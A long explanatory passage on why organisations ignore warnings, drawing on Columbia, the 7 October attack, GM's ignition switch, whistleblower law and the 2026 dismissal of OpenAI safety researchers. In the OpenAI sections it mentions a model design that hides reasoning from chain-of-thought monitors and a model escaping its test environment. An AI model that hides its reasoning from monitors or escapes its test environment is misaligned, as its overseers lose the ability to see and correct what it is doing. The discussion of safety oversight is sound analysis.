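Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch pictures, spoke to Wayne Hale, a senior shuttle manager, on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day, Bob White, a manager at a contractor, phoned Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration. That same day, Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed the manager of his engineering office to ask whether NASA could "beg" for outside help.

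Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department on the seventh day, and officials there began to look for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard about the search and asked senior colleagues whether any of them had a requirement for the images. None did, so she had the search stopped, which ended Page's and White's requests. Rocha's request got no further than the engineering managers, and he learned that the shuttle programme would not ask for images.

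None of these requests had gone through the required channel, which ran up the mission's chain of command to a flight controller who could formally ask the military. Rocha's team had gone through the engineering department instead, and the board found that managers therefore saw the images as something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed. The informal route was fast, and the Defense Department began acting on Hale's telephone call that morning. But it left no record that anyone required the images, so Ham could cancel the search without overruling anybody. Someone with authority would have had to answer a formal request, though they might still have refused it.

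The burden of proof was again reversed. Managers wanted evidence that images were needed before asking for them, but the engineers needed the images to get that evidence. Ham had also said at a meeting that NASA could do little about foam damage during the flight. The board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

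### A plan that seemed imaginary

People can explain away an enemy's preparations, just as they can explain away a damaged part. In May 2022 Israeli military intelligence obtained a detailed plan by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, to overrun communities and bases in southern Israel. The Israelis called it Jericho Wall. Officers in the division guarding the Gaza border wrote that they could not yet tell whether Hamas had fully accepted the plan, according to The New York Times' *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago*.

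On 6 July 2023 a veteran analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, sent an email about a large Hamas exercise. The Jerusalem Post reported that two companies of elite fighters had rehearsed with jeeps and motorcycles in front of senior commanders. They had used the same quotation from the Quran that appeared at the top of Hamas's attack plan. A colonel called the scenario "totally imaginative" and proposed waiting patiently. The analyst replied, "I utterly refute that the scenario is imaginary," in an exchange quoted by The Independent. Some colleagues agreed with her, and one recalled the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in 1973, which had also seemed imaginary before it happened. On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostage.

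*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) contrasts Israel's failure before the Hamas attack of October 2023 with the American failure before September 2001. American agencies had not put the evidence together, whereas Israeli analysts had, but their leaders refused to consider it. Those leaders believed that Hamas wanted to govern Gaza quietly and could not mount a large attack. They could therefore see a Hamas exercise as posturing, and each exercise that no attack followed seemed to confirm their belief.

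However, information also failed to reach senior officers. According to ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, nobody told Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, about the plan until after the attack, and some senior officers who read it did not know that Israel had found its core in 2018. Most of those who discussed the plan thought Hamas was building up its forces for a later date. The exercise did not prove them wrong, because Hamas would have rehearsed the plan whether it meant to attack in three months or in five years. But the exercise was strong evidence for the analyst's warning that Hamas was acquiring the ability to carry out the plan. The army could have put more troops on the border without knowing the date.

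### Why the devil's advocate did not help

Israel had tried to prevent this. After the surprise attack of 1973, military intelligence set up a small devil's advocate unit to argue against whatever most analysts believed. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the intelligence research division, wrote in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the unit's papers went directly to the director of military intelligence and all major decision makers. The unit could therefore bypass the ordinary reporting chain, as recommended under the first explanation.

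One difficulty is that readers expect a devil's advocate to disagree. Suppose such a unit writes a contrary paper in 95% of dangerous cases and 90% of harmless ones. Its objection alone then multiplies the odds of danger by less than 1.06, so a 1% chance of danger stays below 1.1%. To learn more, readers must study the argument, which busy commanders may not do. An objection from an analyst who rarely sounds the alarm is much stronger evidence of danger. In a 2001 laboratory study, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced better solutions when a member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate.

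Official sceptics may also share the beliefs they are supposed to question. In the weeks before the attack, the Israeli army set up "red teams" to re-examine its assumptions about Hamas. ynet reports that they delivered their conclusions at the end of September 2023 and largely agreed with the prevailing view. Hanauer and Connell found that Israeli intelligence had no formal process for bringing dissenting analysts into its assessments. The analyst who had studied the plan could send emails, but nobody had to answer them with evidence. The devil's advocate unit had no power to send soldiers to the border.

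### Three ways of treating information

In *A typology of organisational cultures* (2004), the American sociologist Ron Westrum described three types of organisation, which differ in how they treat bad news. In a *pathological* organisation, people use information to gain power, and they punish whoever brings bad news. In a *bureaucratic* one, people care more about rules and their departments' territory, and they tend to neglect the messenger. In a *generative* one, people care most about the mission, so they look for bad news and train staff to bring it. On this scheme, the handling of the Columbia requests was bureaucratic, since the engineers asked in the wrong way and the matter lapsed.

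Westrum relied mainly on examples. The largest body of survey evidence comes from software companies. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim drew on more than 23,000 survey responses in *Accelerate* (2018) and found that people who described their organisation as generative also reported faster and more reliable software delivery. But the same people rated both the culture and the results, and staff at a successful company may well rate its culture more highly because of that success. Releasing software is also very different from preventing disasters.

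An organisation that has had an accident is not necessarily pathological in Westrum's sense, and NASA does not fit neatly into any one of his types. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that NASA stopped flying to repair a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, and the booster engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had earlier obtained a two-month delay over a different problem. NASA acted on clear dangers but explained away ambiguous ones. Westrum's types are probably more useful for asking how a particular team treated its last piece of bad news than for grading a whole organisation.

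### Who has to prove what

If organisations explain warnings away, one remedy is to make those who want to proceed show that it is safe. They cannot prove this absolutely, just as Thiokol's engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, so the standard has to be achievable. For instance, they might have to show that conditions are within the range that engineers have tested, or run a new test.

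Under that rule, Mulloy would have had to make the case for launching Challenger at 26°F. His evidence included two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, but those tests used a special rig rather than a real joint, and 30°F is warmer than 26°F. The engineers could have pointed this out without having to predict a disaster, and NASA would have had to wait for a warmer day or do better tests.

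The other half of the remedy is to have warnings and dissent judged by people who do not depend on those who want to carry on. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. Vaughan says that NASA created the office without that authority, and that local safety staff still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. After Columbia, the accident board called for an independent body to control technical decisions, with its own funds and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA later also adopted a formal procedure for dissent.

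A serious objection to all this is that any complicated system has to treat some anomalies as normal. The shuttle had about 60,000 component parts, and NASA placed more than 700 of them in the same category of danger as the boosters. If each of 700 parts had a 1% chance of showing an unexplained anomaly before a launch, an average flight would have seven, and fewer than one launch in a thousand would have none. A rule against flying with any unexplained anomaly would have ended the programme, and an independent body that had to investigate every one would soon have been as overloaded as the FBI's analysts.

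The objection is right that engineers must accept some anomalies, but they can be strict about their reasons. Feynman gave the example of a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Nobody should say the bridge has a safety factor of three, because the beam was not designed to crack at all, just as the O-rings were not designed to erode. An organisation can accept an anomaly because it understands the cause and has tested how bad the damage can get, and it can write down a limit beforehand. Someone outside the project should have to agree before work continues past that limit. A safe return is a poor reason for moving the limit, because every lucky flight would then make the next, riskier one look normal.

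## Third explanation: people keep quiet because speaking is costly

Many people who notice a danger never mention it, or understate it, because they expect to suffer for speaking plainly. Shorter escalation paths and a fairer burden of proof would not help much in these cases, because managers would have nothing to pass on or judge.

People dislike giving bad news even when it is not their fault. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed this in an experiment reported in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). Participants had to tell another student to phone home. Some knew that very good news was waiting, and others that it was very bad. Those with bad news were less likely to say which kind it was. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, because people kept mum about undesirable messages. The warehouse supervisor who writes "slight odour" in the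 log similarly passes on the message but leaves out the part that would worry the reader.

At work, people have more to lose. The management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said they had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Some feared punishment, but others worried about seeming negative or damaging a relationship, or thought that speaking would change nothing. The sample is small, and keeping quiet once in a career is much less serious than routinely hiding dangers. Still, the study suggests that silence is common and not limited to workplaces where people are afraid.

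Silence can also be reasonable. The technician who smells ammonia has a 6.6% chance of having found a real danger, so reporting it has about a 93% chance of adding to the technician's record of false alarms. If the manager acts on one such report in five, reporting has about a 1.3% chance of preventing an accident. Everyone in the building would benefit from a prevented accident, but the technician alone bears the embarrassment of a false alarm.

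### What silence does to the figures

Organisations often judge safety by counting reports, which can be badly misleading if some teams speak more freely than others. The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson encountered this problem in a study of medication errors in eight hospital units, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She had expected the better teams to make fewer errors, but units with better leadership and working relationships had more recorded errors. She attributed this to their staff being more willing to report and discuss mistakes. A researcher who did not know the error figures visited the units and found large differences in how openly people talked about errors, which supported her explanation. Eight units are too few to establish a general law, but the study shows why a low count should be treated with suspicion.

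Suppose one ward makes 20 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 30 and reports 30%. The first files 16 reports and the second files 9, so the more dangerous ward looks almost twice as safe. A manager who rewards low report counts will make this worse, since hiding errors is easier than preventing them.

The hospital can correct for this with a second source, such as patients' charts. If reviewers read a random sample of charts from the second ward and find 40 errors, of which staff had reported 12, the reporting rate is about 30%. Dividing the nine monthly reports by 0.3 gives 30 errors a month, which is the true figure. This method still underestimates the total if some errors appear in neither reports nor charts.

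Fear also changes what managers should conclude when they hear nothing. If fear suppresses half of all reports in the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 35 true and 495 false ones remain. Each report is as credible as before, because 6.6% of them are still true. But the organisation misses 65 of the 100 dangers instead of 30, and the chance of danger when nobody has reported anything doubles, from 0.34% to 0.69%. A manager who does not know that people are afraid will therefore be more reassured by silence than they should be.

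Fear probably suppresses uncertain warnings more than confident ones. People who are sure of a danger will often speak despite the risk, while people who only suspect one wait for better evidence. So an organisation that punishes false alarms mainly loses early, ambiguous warnings, which leave the most time to act.

### Why a truthful warning gets discounted

Even when someone speaks up, the listener may believe only part of what they say. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, explains how this can happen between two perfectly rational people. In their model, one person knows something relevant to a decision the other will make. Speaking brings no penalty or reward in itself, the listener cannot check what the speaker says, and the two want somewhat different things.

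Suppose the danger from the compressor is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100. The manager wants the strength of the response to match the danger. The technician, who would breathe the gas, always wants a response 10 points stronger. Each dislikes a response more the further it is from the one they want.

If the manager took every number at face value, a technician who judged the danger to be 40 would say 50. The manager would learn to subtract 10, the technician would then add 20, and soon the manager could learn nothing from the numbers. Only vaguer messages can stay credible, and with these figures there are just two, "low" for a danger below 30 and "high" for a danger above it. The manager responds with the average of each range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". At a danger of exactly 30, the technician wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The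 technician therefore prefers to say "high" above 30 and "low" below it, so neither person has a reason to change.

A technician who judges the danger to be 90 therefore gets a response of 65. The manager is being reasonable, because a technician who judged it to be 35 would have used the same word. The further apart their interests are, the less the technician can convey. If the technician wanted a response at least 25 points stronger than the manager did, the manager would learn nothing from any message, and the response would be 50 every time.

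The same reasoning makes some warnings unusually convincing. Suppose a supervisor whose bonus depends on output wants a response 10 points *weaker* than the manager does. The supervisor will say "low" for any danger up to 70 and "high" only above that, so the manager will respond to "high" with 85. An alarm from someone who would rather not raise it deserves more weight than the same alarm from a known worrier. But reassurance from that supervisor gives the manager little information, since it covers every danger from 0 to 70.

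Real managers don't calculate like this, but many do ask what a person wants before deciding how far to believe them. That is a problem for safety staff, whose job is to want more caution than everyone else. They can partly overcome it with evidence the listener can check, such as a gas meter reading of 90, which means the same whoever reports it.

### Making it easier to speak

Whether someone speaks depends roughly on whether

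p × B > r × L

where p is the chance that speaking prevents harm, B is how much the person cares about preventing it, r is the chance of retaliation and L is what retaliation would cost them. Doubling p encourages people to speak as much as halving r does. So an organisation can reduce silence by punishing people less or by listening to them more.

An anonymous channel reduces r by hiding the reporter's name, but this may not be enough if the report describes a meeting that only three people attended. The recipient also needs a way to ask questions, such as a two-way mailbox that keeps the reporter anonymous. Anonymity also makes sources hard to count, because five messages could come from five people or from one. An intermediary who knows the names and keeps them secret can solve this. Some schemes go further by holding a report until a second one matches it, or by randomising answers so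 that none exposes its author. Even a simple confidential channel may be missing when it is needed. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* (2024) cites a Washington Post report that an investigation into the conduct of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave employees no way to share information confidentially.

Laws against retaliation make punishment less likely and reduce the employee's loss if it happens, since a dismissed employee can sue for compensation. But a case can take years, and employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for speaking up. A law can help by requiring the employer to prove that it would have dismissed the person even if they had kept quiet.

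Access to the board works mainly by increasing p. It lets someone whose managers are the problem bypass them and reach people who can overrule them. But directors usually meet only a few times a year, and they may ask the same managers to explain the report.

A route outside the company matters most when the board will not act either. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of the AI developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Secrecy agreements can also stop people from using an outside route, even if nobody threatens them. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators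 Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that five US senators questioned OpenAI that summer about employee agreements that might have deterred staff from reporting risks to regulators.

### California's reporting duties

California put several of these remedies into law with Senate Bill 53, which its governor signed on 29 September 2025. That June, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended clear protection for whistleblowers as one way to learn more than AI companies choose to publish.

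A "large frontier developer" must offer an anonymous channel. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet this definition, according to Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

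Such a company must have a reasonable internal process through which a "covered employee" can report anonymously. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must give a summary of reports and responses to its officers and directors, except any whom a report implicates. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that companies must give staff written notice of their rights each year.

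The monthly update is a sensible response to the people who told Milliken and her colleagues that speaking up was futile. A reporter who hears nothing useful for two months knows it may be time to take the concern elsewhere. The quarterly summary prevents managers from keeping a report from the board indefinitely. However, the law sets no deadline for a decision, so a company could send "we are still looking into it" every month. The board may also wait up to three months for a summary, which is a long time if a model is already escaping its test environment.

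Many warnings fall outside these rules. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that this could mean most of a company's safety and security staff or only a small team. Contractors often test AI models for dangerous behaviour, but according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, an amendment removed them from its whistleblower protections. A catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An engineer who notices a gap in the monitoring of AI agents may not know whether it could lead to that. All employees are still protected if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law.

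An employee who honestly reports a suspicion on thin evidence may also have no claim under this part of the law if the company discovers their name and retaliates. Good faith is enough to use the anonymous channel, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is tiny for a company with revenue above $500 million, although the employee can also sue for damages. According to Plural Policy's digest of the bill, an employee who wins can recover legal fees too, which makes suing more realistic.

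### Company promises and outside assessors

Companies can promise more than the law requires, and a few have. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers on 65 criteria, including whether they encourage staff to speak up. On that criterion, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, and OpenAI scored 25%. Most of the others scored 10% or less.

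Anthropic's policy let staff report violations anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy, and the company promised a way to take reports about that executive's conduct to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use agreements that could stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI mentioned a whistleblower procedure in its policy but did not promise not to retaliate. Yet OpenAI scored 90% both for its internal safety advisory group and for oversight by a committee of its board. On paper, it had senior people to consider warnings but offered little protection to staff who raised them. The scores measure only what companies wrote in these documents, and a company may have better protections in its staff handbook or may ignore the ones it has published.

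Outside evaluators offer another route for warnings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposed in September 2026 that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with access like that of employees. An evaluator would first report concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government body, under conditions the company and the evaluator had agreed beforehand. Individual evaluators who reported serious dangers to the authorities would also be protected.

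Evaluators do not need a promotion from the company, so they may find it easier than employees to deliver bad news. They still have reasons to soften it if they hope for another contract or a job there. The paper therefore suggests that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and wait before joining a company they have assessed. It also acknowledges that companies may refuse to volunteer if evaluators can go to the government. Most importantly, evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and the paper warns that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

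### Three dismissals at OpenAI

That risk became a public controversy in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

All three had argued inside OpenAI for keeping AI systems easy to monitor. Current models write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers read them to see what a model is trying to do. OpenAI had changed the design of its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, so it could do more thinking without writing it down. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, Balesni helped write a proposal that companies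 should avoid designs that hide this reasoning, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about Astra's design, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research who was helping METR with its investigation. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

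OpenAI said the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduced, it described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had discussed in public. It said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it encouraged critical debate about safety, and that it generally kept employment matters private. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

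The researchers said that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak was told it was the way he had communicated with METR, although he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. Wang was told that she had opened an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that she had asked the company to remove it. She said she opened a message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. All three denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denied being the source of any leak to The Information. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". Korbak believed he was really dismissed because he had spent months warning about monitoring.

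In an open letter of 8 October, the three safety researchers fired by OpenAI wrote that the company's communications about their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they had followed "the working norms of the time" and that staff no longer knew where they stood. Wang later said she worried employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

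OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule each of them broke. The source of The Information's story is also unknown. Without these facts, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI dismissed three people for serious misconduct, used minor breaches as an excuse, or made an honest mistake during a hurried search for a leak, a possibility Balesni himself raised. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of Congress asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

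It is also hard to know how many colleagues are afraid. The public evidence comes mostly from the dismissed researchers, who say that former colleagues have told them they are afraid. But the dismissals could silence people even if OpenAI was entirely justified. As Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* argues, a company that had retaliated against its critics would have strong reasons to deny it, so staff cannot learn much from a denial. This is Crawford and Sobel's problem with the roles reversed, because employees now have to discount what the company tells them. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in the newsletter thezvi about OpenAI's statement that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which it would have made whether or not it was sincere.

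Written rules would be more convincing, because staff could check whether OpenAI kept to them. The letter asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". Anthropic did something like this in October when it gave METR staff access similar to its employees'. It told its own staff to share information with METR, except for certain categories such as model designs. A rule like that spares employees from guessing what they may share, and so protects the company from their wrong guesses.

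### When people speak and nothing changes

Fear cannot explain every failure, because people have often given clear warnings that had no effect. Roger Boisjoly argued openly against launching Challenger, and the Israeli analyst who studied Hamas's exercise contradicted a colonel in writing. At OpenAI, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time, according to the congressional letter that Constantin describes, which cites The New York Times. An anonymous channel would not have changed the executives' answer.

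Open disagreement was also common at OpenAI before the dismissals. Jan Leike, who helped lead one of its safety teams, disagreed with the leadership about priorities for a long time before resigning in 2024. In 2026 Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Some staff urged managers to contact the police about a user who later carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada.

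Inquiries find warnings that people sent more easily than worries they kept to themselves, which usually leave no trace. So a collection of disasters will contain too many cases of people who spoke up and were ignored, and too few of people who said nothing. The Columbia investigation is a rare exception. It found an unsent email by Rodney Rocha, the engineer who had asked for pictures of the shuttle's wing, in which he called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

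Rocha had spoken up before he fell silent. Similarly, the Challenger engineers argued for half an hour, then said nothing when NASA asked if anyone disagreed. In the formula, each refusal lowers p, the chance that speaking will help, so even people who were never afraid can give up. An organisation that ignores warnings will probably receive fewer of them, and its managers may take the decline as a sign that things are improving.

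To find out which problem it has, a company could ask its staff anonymously whether they have held back a safety concern in the past year, and why. If many have, it needs better protection for people who speak up or better answers to their reports. If few have, but many past reports never received a decision, making it even easier to speak will only add to the reports waiting for one.

### Grievances and leaks

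Protected channels can also attract reports that have little to do with danger. Employees may use them to complain about pay, to attack a rival or to make it harder for the company to dismiss them. Making it safe to speak brings in more reports, but each one is weaker evidence, because the few people who speak when it is risky probably believe what they say.

Sorting the reports takes fairly little time. If a channel receives 200 a year and each takes half an hour, that is 100 hours. Investigating them takes far more work, so the person who sorts them has to be able to recognise a technical claim worth checking, even inside an angry complaint about a manager. A grudge is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not make the evidence false, and someone who has fallen out with the head of a project may also be the only person willing to describe its faults.

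Leaks are a harder problem because AI companies have real secrets that thieves or competitors could misuse, so a company cannot let every employee decide what to tell outsiders. California's law deals with this by protecting reports about a catastrophic risk only if they go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, or other covered employees who have the power to investigate or correct the problem. The attorney general may pass the reports on to other parts of government, but the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Journalists and non-profit evaluators are not among the permitted recipients, so an employee who needs an outside expert's opinion usually depends on the employer's permission.

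Anthropic's rule for METR gives such permission in advance but excludes model designs, which are what Balesni and his colleagues were worried about. A company could instead let a few embedded evaluators examine the designs on its own premises and computers, without taking copies away. An employee could then discuss even the most secret part of a model with an independent expert without needing Signal.

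## Fourth explanation: nobody is obliged to act, so the remedy is fixed triggers and named owners

People can have time to read a warning, understand it and be unafraid to discuss it, yet still do nothing because receiving it gives none of them a duty to act. This happened at General Motors (GM), the American carmaker, for most of a decade with warnings about an ignition switch.

In 2002 a GM engineer approved an ignition switch that turned much more easily than the company's specification allowed. In some small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, a heavy key ring could turn the switch out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM recalled the first cars in February 2014 and later paid compensation for 124 deaths.

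GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why this had taken so long. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) says that in February 2005 GM advised dealers to tell customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. In March, engineers took proposed solutions to two committees. One committee included engineers from across the car's systems, so that somebody would notice if a fault in one part affected another. But the engineers investigating the Cobalt did not realise that a stall also disabled the airbags. Valukas told a US Senate subcommittee, in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), that they saw no safety defect, so the committees debated whether any repair was worth its cost.

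In 2007 GM asked an engineer to study the problem. *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, a review by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Valukas's finding that the engineer received no deadline and no instructions about what to produce. By 2011 staff knew that airbags in Cobalts were repeatedly failing to inflate and that the switch might be to blame. In April 2013 they learned that GM had strengthened the switch in 2006 without changing its part number, which explained why newer cars had fewer failures. GM still took another ten months to issue the recall. When the recall committee met that December, nobody told its members about the deaths.

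Valukas wrote that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees", but he could not work out who had made the decisions (NAFUSA, *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014). The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes what GM staff called the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting nodded at a plan, left the room and did nothing. Aerossurance points out that Valukas gave no evidence of how common this was.

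An article in ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, argues that Valukas judged GM's lawyers with hindsight, but it agrees with him about the committees. Lawyers who had reported a problem to the right committee could reasonably feel they had done their duty. No one told them that a meeting would take six months to arrange, because "the delay simply accrued". Taking charge of a problem could also be expensive. If the people in charge of one vehicle model wanted a change that affected other models, they became responsible for the cost in those models too.

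The other explanations also apply to GM. In 2007 the company had a police report in its files that could have helped connect the switch to the airbags, but no engineer investigating the switch reported seeing it until 2014, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). In 2005, engineers had dismissed the stalls as an inconvenience. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputed even this, telling Valukas he had left out evidence that top managers considered stalling a safety defect. But these explanations don't explain the years after 2011 very well, when staff knew about the failures and suspected the cause, but nobody had a deadline for deciding.

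### Building an escalation path

An escalation path should ensure that someone is always obliged to act on a warning. The table shows how the ammonia warehouse might write such a path.

| Part | Rule in the warehouse | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| What staff must report | Any smell of ammonia, even if it has a likely harmless cause | The technician decides alone that it is only oil and walks on |
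| Severity level | Level 1 for a faint smell, level 2 for a second report or a high meter reading, level 3 if anyone feels ill | A serious warning waits in a log with forty minor ones |
| Named recipient and deputy | The shift supervisor, or the duty engineer if the supervisor is away | Each manager assumes that another is dealing with it |
| Acknowledgement | The recipient records their name, the time and the next step | The sender believes that an unread message has arrived |
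| Time limit | After ten minutes without an acknowledgement, the system phones the maintenance manager, and ten minutes later the site director | A delay grows although nobody chose it |
| Bypass route | The technician may phone the site's safety officer directly | A manager who dismisses the warning, or caused the problem, can stop it |
| Right to stop | The shift supervisor may switch off any compressor without asking | The person who knows about the danger has to wait for someone with authority |
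| Right to restart | The safety officer decides, after a leak test | Pressure to resume work ends the stoppage before anyone finds the cause |
| Answer to the reporter | The supervisor tells the technician by the next day what happened and why | The technician concludes that reporting is pointless |

The first rule should name something people can observe, not a conclusion they have to reach. GM's engineers would not have reported the Cobalt under a rule about "safety defects", because they did not think it had one. A rule about any car that loses power while moving would have covered it.

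Severity levels need similar care. Staff told Valukas that cost should not matter once they had identified a safety problem, so the way a problem was handled depended on whether somebody labelled it a safety problem. An organisation can reduce the risk of rating a problem too low by setting the level according to the worst harm that could plausibly follow, and by requiring a second person to agree before anyone lowers it.

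Warnings have to go to a person, because a committee can receive one without any member feeling responsible for it. A deputy covers absences. If the supervisor answers 90% of calls and the duty engineer, as deputy, answers 90% of those the supervisor misses, only 1% go unanswered. The deputy doesn't help if both are in the same meeting with their phones off. The owner also needs a budget, or the organisation will repeat GM's problem, where it was cheaper not to own anything.

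An *acknowledgement* is a recorded confirmation that a named person has received a warning and owns the next step, so a receipt showing that someone opened an email is not enough. The last person to acknowledge the warning owns it until the next person does. When the FBI handled the Phoenix memo, Ellen closed her task when Jane agreed to take the memo over, but the computer system then showed no open task for Jane.

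The time limits at each level add up, so each one has to be short. In the warehouse, an unanswered warning reaches the site director in 20 minutes. With one-day limits, it would take two days. But someone can acknowledge a warning promptly and then do nothing for years, so there must be a second limit for making a decision. If GM had given each level of management 90 days to decide on its 2007 investigation, the investigation would have passed four levels within a year.

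Automatic escalation can also overwhelm the people at the top. If supervisors let the deadline pass on 20% of the 1,060 reports in the earlier example, the manager receives 212, of which 198 are false. Supervisors therefore need a quick way to close a harmless report, such as writing one sentence on why they think it is harmless. An auditor can then check a sample of those sentences.

The right to stop work and the right to restart it should usually belong to different people. Someone who switches off a compressor by mistake can switch it on again an hour later, but restarting a leaking one may cause harm that can't be undone, so it makes sense to let many people stop the work and very few restart it. The person responsible for output is a poor choice to be the sole approver of a restart, since they are under the most pressure to approve it.

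### NASA's formal dissent

NASA's procedure for formal dissent has several of these parts. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how it works at the Goddard Space Flight Center. Anyone can use it if they substantially disagree with a decision and think it important enough for higher management to review. The dissent goes through a "technical authority", a chain of engineers, safety staff and medical officers that runs alongside the project managers. The engineering and safety chains have separate funding and report to different people.

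Both sides first agree on what the disagreement is. Each then describes the risks as it sees them, and a decision follows. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal level by level, up to NASA's Administrator, and NASA forbids retribution.

In an earlier version of NASA's dissent process, the two sides wrote a joint memo. The *Dissenting Opinion Process* required the manager who received it to record the decision on the memo, give the dissenter a copy and support the dissenter's right to appeal. The *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* pointed out that even if the memo did not settle the argument, it gave the next manager a clear account to base a decision on.

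This procedure would have helped Rodney Rocha, the engineer who wrote an angry email about the missing photographs of Columbia's wing and never sent it. It would have given him an accepted way to go over his managers' heads and entitled him to a recorded decision. But dissenters are expected to bring "a well-supported argument" based on data, and Rocha wanted the photographs because he lacked data, so he might have lost. The procedure also calls for a "timely" review, which is much weaker than a limit in hours when a shuttle has only days left in orbit.

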